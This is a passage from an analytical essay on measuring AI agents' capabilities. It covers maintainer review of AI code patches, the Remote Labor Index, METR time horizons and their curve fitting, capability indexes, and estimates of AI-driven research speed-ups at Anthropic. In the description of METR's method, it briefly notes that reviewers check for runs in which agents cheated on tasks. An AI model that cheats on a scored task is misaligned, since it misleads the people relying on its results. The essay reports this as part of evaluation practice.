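That study used a small sample, an old model and METR's own reviewers. For a larger comparison in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. To allow for such disagreement, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. However, the agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

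*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) repeats the comparison with later models and harder standards. For this benchmark, the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would insist on before accepting a change. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the hardest 50.

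One of the tasks was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. A user would see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line would be saved. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the model's code, although the request did not cover it.

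Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and a language model does part of the grading. Their scores are also dated, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0. To test whether models meet a project's unstated standards, the maintainers had to write those standards down, and a developer could now train a model on similar criteria. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task doing this, which suggests how much work it would take to do the same for every project.

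Real projects accept much of the work that agents submit. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers proposed changes to the code that sets up servers and networks. Projects accepted 78.9% of changes from people, 76.3% of those that disclosed an agent's involvement, and 87.4% of agents' changes that didn't disclose it. Within the same project, however, agents' changes were accepted less often than people's, by 4 percentage points when the agent's role was undisclosed and about 10 points when it was disclosed. The 87.4% rate seems to result from agents working more often in projects that accept most changes.

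Acceptance doesn't prove that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 accepted fixes that agents had written to speed up slow code. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of the 28 cases that could be checked, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence of an improvement.

If reviewers supply the standards that agents miss, faster coding should create more work for reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this in records from 718 firms. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, summarised in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers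 more productive?*, found a similar gap. Agents that worked alongside a programmer raised the number of lines written by 741% and the number of proposed changes by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, and some releases contain more than others, but the difference between 65% and 20% suggests that much of the gain is lost between writing a change and releasing it.

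### Freelance briefs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that people have been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

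When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of its 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, though with better supporting software than earlier models had used. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 projects, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

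The rise from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. People judged these results, and the projects were work that clients had paid for. The all-or-nothing comparison also counts a project as a failure even if the agent's work needed only ten minutes of correction.

But a freelance brief is a bounded task. The client has already decided what to commission and will usually recognise it when it arrives. If a small hotel pays for a booking page, the freelancer's job ends when the page works. The score would not reflect the work left to the hotel's staff, who have to notice later that guests keep booking the wrong weekend, work out that the calendar starts on a Sunday, and consider whether regular guests would rather telephone.

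Failures also do more damage in a continuing job. A client who dislikes one delivery can throw it away and hire someone else, while a bookkeeper's bad entry in January may distort every report until December. To test whether an agent can do a job, evaluators could give it the same client for a year. Later requests would depend on earlier ones, a few would be based on a mistake that the agent should point out, and the evaluators would score the work only at the end.

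### Judgement

Judgement is the ability to choose well when no rule or test decides the answer. It's easy to mistake for knowledge because people with good judgement in a field usually know a lot about it. The engineer from Google Docs describes a decision that shows the difference.

After Google bought Writely, the team had to choose a new storage system. One meeting covered 14 options, and the team eventually narrowed the list to two. The Google Drive team's system already handled files and would have made the two products easier to combine later, but it couldn't keep a document's detailed history. Bigtable, a database that many Google teams relied on, needed extra work, and colleagues said it was slow and unreliable. The engineer spent weeks reading design documents and talking to people, some of whom favoured the system they had built. Much of what they said was out of date.

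The team chose Bigtable, which became Google's standard storage system. The other system only ever served one minor product, which closed a few years later. To make the choice, the engineer had to judge how much weight to give each complaint and each promise. More documentation would hardly have settled the question, because the existing documents conflicted, and the difficulty did not lie in keeping track of many steps. It took years to find out whether the choice was right, and even then one good outcome might have been luck.

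Greenblatt's impression from working with models is that their judgement is improving, but more slowly than their general skill as agents. This fits what their makers report. Anthropic's own assessment of the November models that raised the Remote Labor Index score to 41.3% mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### How steady progress can look like none

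People who expect AI progress to slow down often cite research judgement as an obstacle. They say no training method can supply the missing feedback, because it takes years to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing and even expert reviewers are often wrong about it. They add that each new model still proposes experiments nobody would want to run.

In August 2026, a researcher at MATS, a training programme for work on AI safety, tested whether that last observation is good evidence. The researcher asked each of 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in roughly 500 lines of code. In the experiment, a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both plan their moves by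 searching through possible continuations of the game.

Each model made three attempts, and the researcher checked them against 14 requirements. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The code from o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. From GPT-5 onward, most attempts succeeded, and with GPT-5.6 all three did.

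Someone who asked only whether the experiment worked would have seen almost nothing but failure until GPT-5 and then a sudden jump. The number of requirements met, however, had been rising since GPT-3.5. Chances multiply here as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model has the same independent chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all 14 is

$$0.80^{14} \approx 0.04 \qquad 0.95^{14} \approx 0.49 \qquad 0.99^{14} \approx 0.87$$

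A model that improves from 80% to 95% on each requirement goes from nearly always failing to succeeding about half the time.

The researcher also argues that the job would have looked impossible to train for in 2023, because models' attempts were so bad that an automatic check could not have ranked them. Once models began to produce partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements separated the better attempts from the worse. How hard work is to verify may therefore depend as much on what today's models produce as on the work itself.

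This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a run of useless proposals that models are making no progress, but it is a weaker reason to expect fast progress in judgement. Irving and colleagues had already chosen the experiment and shown that it worked, so the researcher could write the list of requirements from a known answer. Nobody has such a list for deciding which experiment to run next. The reply is also consistent with Greenblatt's observation, since he thinks judgement is improving, but slowly. The researcher is now building benchmarks for partial progress on work of this kind. Experts often disagree about good research ideas, and benchmarks for research ideas will need them to agree on which of two bad proposals is less bad.

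## How the gap is measured

A benchmark score of 80% is hard to compare with anything people do at work, so METR measures tasks in hours of human labour. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### Timing people, then fitting a curve

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length when it has no reliable timings. The suite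 has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent attempts each one six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the agent's success against the logarithm of task length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

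$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *P* equals 0.8.

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve, giving a β of about 0.58 and predicted success rates of 91% on five-minute tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

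A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

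### Running out of long tasks

By spring 2026, the best agents had nearly exceeded what the suite could measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at about 16 hours and warned that its suite cannot reliably measure anything longer. When an agent solves nearly every task, there is no data on the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. As of 6 October, METR had logged no further update to the page, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

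Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite still had plenty of headroom if METR required 80% or 95% success. He is right that 50% is a low standard for work that somebody depends on. But horizons at very high success rates are also hard to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed of progress. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

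The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it estimated how long people would take. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

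It isn't obvious where those two results belong on a chart that measures tasks by the hours they take people. An expert has to judge an evaluation design, and two experts may disagree. Even when a program can score the task, timing people is impractical if each attempt takes months. Estimates of how long a project would have taken people can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

METR has also measured the gap in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, had horizons between $0 and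 $3,300. This measure counts partial progress, but the human figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates of their effort.

### Horizons in other work

METR has compared horizons across several domains outside its main suite. It found similar exponential growth but different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With equal growth rates, a difference in level amounts to a delay. If horizons double every four months, a domain whose horizon is a hundredth as long is

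$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ doublings}$$

behind, or a little over two years. The calculation depends on the slower domain continuing to grow at the same rate, which METR's comparison doesn't guarantee.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter in AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% point at roughly two or three hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though the latter is software engineering.

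Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the 80% horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He argues that automatic grading selects for clear-cut tasks. METR had already acknowledged much of this. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no need to deal with other agents, and few tasks with penalties for mistakes.

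Part of the 33-fold difference may come from whose working time defines a task's length. METR times people who have never seen the project, and says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A researcher who has worked on OpenAI's code for years might do in three hours what would take a newcomer several days. If so, the company's three-hour tasks would be much longer by METR's measure. They would also depend on knowledge that both the newcomer and the agent lack.

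### The distance between the 50% and 80% points

Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, and the ratio of the two horizons is always

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32$$

Real agents have lower ratios. The figures for the two older models come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

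| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded on 80% of tasks that take about 93 minutes and 10% of 16-hour tasks. Its actual curve is at 80% for 27-minute tasks and 33% for 16-hour tasks.

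This could happen because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps by catching its own mistakes. But a mixture of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and its failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but half of the tasks suit it better than the other half. Its 50% horizon is ten hours on the first half and 30 minutes on the second. Across all the tasks together, its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21.

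GPT-5's results support the second explanation. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task near its horizon, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one in 64 of those tasks, but it did so on about a third. A low ratio is therefore a sign of jaggedness, because it means that an agent's success depends in large part on something other than task length. A list of the tasks an agent can do would be more useful than either horizon to someone delegating work.

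### Do people fail differently?

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses the same ratio to argue that models still lack something people have. The title refers to mental functions that shape what people do but leave little trace in the text they produce. One is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course when it goes badly.

The paper found a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and about 0.2 on average from GPT-4 to Mythos. Over the latter period, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio did not change. The paper concludes that models improved mainly by making fewer mistakes per step, while their way of getting through long tasks stayed the same. It reports a ratio of 0.04 for people, which it attributes to their ability to learn during a task and recover from errors.

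In one example, three models from late 2025 were asked to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could write a working board with draggable pieces, but the most common fault was an impossible position, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. In a separate session, Claude Code kept repeating the fault after feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer would probably have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have tried to play the puzzles.

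The example is more persuasive than the ratio. Mineault and colleagues derived the human figure from two points in METR's data, where people succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and about 20% of the 16-hour tasks. A curve through those points, extended back to shorter tasks, reaches 80% success at under four minutes. That would mean skilled professionals fail one in five four-minute tasks, which is hard to believe. The true human curve is probably steeper for short tasks, and its ratio closer to the models'.

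The mix of tasks is a problem here too, and differences between the people being timed make it worse. METR's timings come from many contractors with different skills, so some of the flatness in the human curve may come from pooling strong and weak performers. A contractor can also fail a 16-hour task by giving up, which has little to do with metacognition.

A lower ratio is not always better. Mineault and colleagues' graph lines up the human and model curves where each reaches 80%, and the human curve stays higher as tasks get longer. If the curves were lined up at 50% instead, the human curve would be higher for longer tasks and lower for shorter ones.

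Individual ratios are also noisy. On METR's enlarged suite, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If its 80% horizon is still 27 minutes, the ratio could be between 0.04, the supposed human figure, and 0.17, close to the average for models. Mineault and colleagues may be right that models monitor themselves badly, but these curves aren't evidence of it. Records of when each failure began would be better evidence, because they could show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

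### Ten abilities, ten points each

Time horizons only measure tasks with a clear end. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its measure on human cognitive abilities. Its framework follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over many decades by finding which test scores rise and fall together in people. The framework assigns ten points to each of ten broad abilities, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The framework specifies which abilities to test but not which questions to use, so evaluators can choose their own.

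| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The lowest score is for storing new memories. One test is whether a system keeps following a rule or correction over time without a reminder, as the billing agent would need to do for the northern customer. An agent that writes the rule in a file might pass in practice, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability and are wary of tasks that a system can solve with a workaround.

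Programming isn't on the list because the framework leaves out specialised skills with economic value. A model that can rewrite Bun gets credit only for underlying abilities such as reasoning and reading. The framework therefore helps balance METR's suite, which consists mostly of software tasks. GPT-5's scores predate the rapid gains of 2026 on games with unknown rules, so its seven points for reasoning are a poor guide to current models.

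The total depends heavily on how the list divides the mind. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all things people learn at school, and GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for them. If they counted as a single ability, with equal weight for each of the eight that remained, GPT-5 would score

$$\frac{29/3 + 28}{8 \times 10} \approx 47\%$$

instead of 57%, with no change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but ten equal parts is still a choice. The theory behind the list also describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may vary along different lines.

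Adding up the points is also a problem because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, yet it would remember nothing from the day before. For a job that depends on experience, the lowest score may matter more than the total.

### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It borrows a method from school testing, which has to compare pupils who sat different exams. In its usual form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

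$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the known scores at once gives these values. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. This accounts for scores bunching together near the top of a benchmark.

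The formula has only one *C* for each model, so it can't describe a model that is strong in code and weak in images. It fits well only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Statisticians call a single influence shared by many scores a common factor, and the presence of one in people's test scores is the main reason for speaking of general intelligence.

There is some evidence for one in AI. The two models at the top of the index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also had the two best scores in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, whose games involve no programming knowledge. Fable 5.2 also had the best reported result on the Remote Labor Index, which is graded by people. People rely on indexes like the first one for important estimates. METR used Anthropic's own version in its assessment of the company, and that version had risen 1.9 times as fast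 since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

But coding skill by itself is a less reliable guide. The six agents that scored almost the same on ordinary Python repairs scored very differently in rare languages, and the Qwen team's coding model beat its general-purpose counterpart in mathematics but not in broad knowledge. Marcus points out that Mythos, which stood out on METR's software tasks, was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

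Differences in model age also complicate the measurement. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, so two skills can improve together over the years even if neither helps the other. Comparing models released within a few months of one another removes much of this effect, and the rare-language experiment comes close to such a comparison.

### How easy grading could create a common factor

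Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need tasks whose answers are easy to check. A company that invests heavily in training its models on such tasks may therefore raise their scores on most benchmarks at once, even if their other abilities do not improve.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that models don't differ in general ability at all, but do differ in how much training they have had on checkable tasks, and that this training explains 80% of the variation in scores on each of ten benchmarks. The rest is specific to each benchmark. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.8, and a single factor accounts for

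$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.8}{10} = 82\%$$

of all the variation among the ten. That would look like impressive evidence of general intelligence. Yet if the training didn't carry over to work that is hard to grade, the factor would predict nothing about how well a model handled an angry customer.

The benchmarks that companies publish are also narrow. Mineault and colleagues took 37 of them from three model launches in late 2025 and sorted them by the most demanding mental function each one tests. Almost all tested functions such as planning and logical reasoning, where AI had already made partial progress. The only two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer support. A language model did the sorting, so the exact division is open to question.

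Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up, but it similarly warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

The calculation describes an extreme case, because the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that some of what benchmarks measure carries over to work that a program can't grade.

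Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, since the leaders could have come closest to that standard, but it doesn't show what score a model would need to do an employee's work.

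## Does coding skill alone speed up AI research?

An agent can fall short of what an employer expects and still save its human colleagues a lot of time. If those colleagues build AI systems, they can spend that time building better ones. The argument that coding skill will close the gap has three steps:

1. AI research is largely a matter of writing and running software, so agents that excel at software can do much of it.
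2. When agents do that work faster, AI research as a whole goes faster.
3. Faster research produces systems with what today's agents lack, such as knowledge of undocumented trades, good judgement and the ability to learn on the job.

The third step depends on progress spreading beyond coding. The first two concern what happens inside AI companies, and some evidence about that has been available since the summer of 2026.

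### The superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its turning point is the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define in *Timelines Forecast*. An AI company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would then have 3,000 agents, with the coding capacity of 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

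The coding tasks in the definition of a superhuman coder include setting up an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether to run it, so the definition leaves out judgement. In the forecast, AI progress speeds up substantially once a superhuman coder exists. But Lifland and Jurkovic also guessed that the first one would choose research directions at least as well as the median researcher at a leading AI company. The definition doesn't require this, so the forecast depends on somewhat more than coding skill.

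The title suggests more confidence about the date than the forecasters had. In April 2025, Jurkovic's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and three professional forecasters' combined median was 2033. The year 2027 was one of the most likely single years in their models, but it was earlier than their medians.

One forecasting method started with agents that had mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with clear scores, and added up the time needed to cross seven remaining gaps. One gap was learning to work from a vague description without tests, and much of the argument about coding and AI research depends on how long that will take. At the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic allowed three months for it and Lifland six. The professional forecasters allowed 18 months, more than for any other gap.

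### Which research work is easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt ranks tasks by how easily an agent can check its own work, and he applied this idea to AI research in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research. The table is based on his examples.

| Research work | Easy for an agent to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification | Yes | The agent can compare it, at small scale, with a slow version known to be correct |
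| Build simple internal tools | Mostly | The specification says what the tool should do |
| Try out prompts and the software around a model | Yes, given a good benchmark | Each trial is cheap |
| Build practice environments for reinforcement learning | Unclear | Flaws are hard to spot, and nobody is sure how much they matter |
| Speed up a full-scale training run | No | A proper test is expensive, and some changes alter what the model learns |
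| Think of experiments and interpret the results | No | This takes judgement |

Greenblatt concluded that only a modest part of current AI research consists of software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If agents became extremely good at only those tasks, he expected a moderate speed-up before companies soon ran into some other limit. AI research does involve a lot of software, but much of it is harder to check than a port of Bun, so the first step of the argument is only loosely true.

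Greenblatt still changed his forecasts substantially. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave about a 6% chance that "powerful AI", roughly a system at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027. He based this partly on METR's time horizons, which were then on course to reach 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 16 hours by May 2026. In April, Greenblatt had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. His reasons included two generations of models that had beaten his expectations and the very large software projects he had watched agents carry out. He described the numbers as unstable guesses.

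Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in May. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He says he reached this view reluctantly and from public information. His estimate is about twice the earlier one, though both forecasters are well informed and evidently looked at much the same record of coding progress.

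### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the second step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and surveys of employees. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

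METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI raised the rate from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

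Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding by writing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement carried by ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

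Zvi Mowshowitz writes on the blog thezvi that a doubling in late 2026 would be several months ahead of the timetable in the *AI 2027* scenario. But Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents could complete by a factor of more than 100. At 80% success, those tasks were about nine minutes long at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The companies differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, research may speed up well before agents can work alone for long. An agent that could never run a project can still help a researcher a lot by doing thirty ten-minute jobs a day.

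There are good reasons to doubt the size of the speed-up. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. The index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where agents improve fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Naam attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

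Some errors could have the opposite effect. METR listed signs that certain growth rates had risen again recently, and evidence that the index sometimes understates gains in real use.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and its own team disagreed about how to read the material. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a plausible reason, but Anthropic's public statements have also left things out. Its public report in August said that the speed-up from AI was substantial but still short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the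 company's overall speed-up was more than double. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

### Amdahl's law

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls, employees using the company's strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

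A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be right. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does:

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If part of the work goes 12 times as fast and the whole goes twice as fast, then

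$$f = \frac{1 - 1/2}{1 - 1/12} = \frac{6}{11} \approx 55\%$$

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, with 55 spent on coding and 45 on choosing the experiment, waiting for it to run and arguing about the result. If coding became 12 times as fast, the project would take about 50 days, and if coding took no time, it would still take 45.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 12 times faster | 30 times faster | Instant |
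|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* works at 30 times human speed. Once agents are fast, making them even faster speeds up research only a little, but giving them a larger share of the work speeds it up a lot.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how Anthropic's researchers spend their days. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. People who have just received a much better tool may also judge it by the tasks where it helps most.

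The formula also describes the speed of labour, while METR's doubling describes how fast models improve. Greenblatt suggests a strict definition of labour speed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up in exchange for having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

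Even if researchers really do work faster, AI models improve by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up the discovery of better training methods by 15%. Jurkovic assumed that such methods accounted for half of all progress in 2024, so the models would improve about 7.5% faster.

METR's result is hard to fit to these guesses. If growth in computing power supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and carried on at the same pace, a doubling overall would need the other half to triple:

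$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

If every further 50% in productivity brought another 15%, tripling would require researchers to be about 24 times as productive, twice what even Anthropic's enthusiastic staff report. Something in this reasoning must be wrong. Limited computing power may slow researchers less than Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, METR's estimate of a doubling may be too high, or causes other than faster labour may have contributed more.

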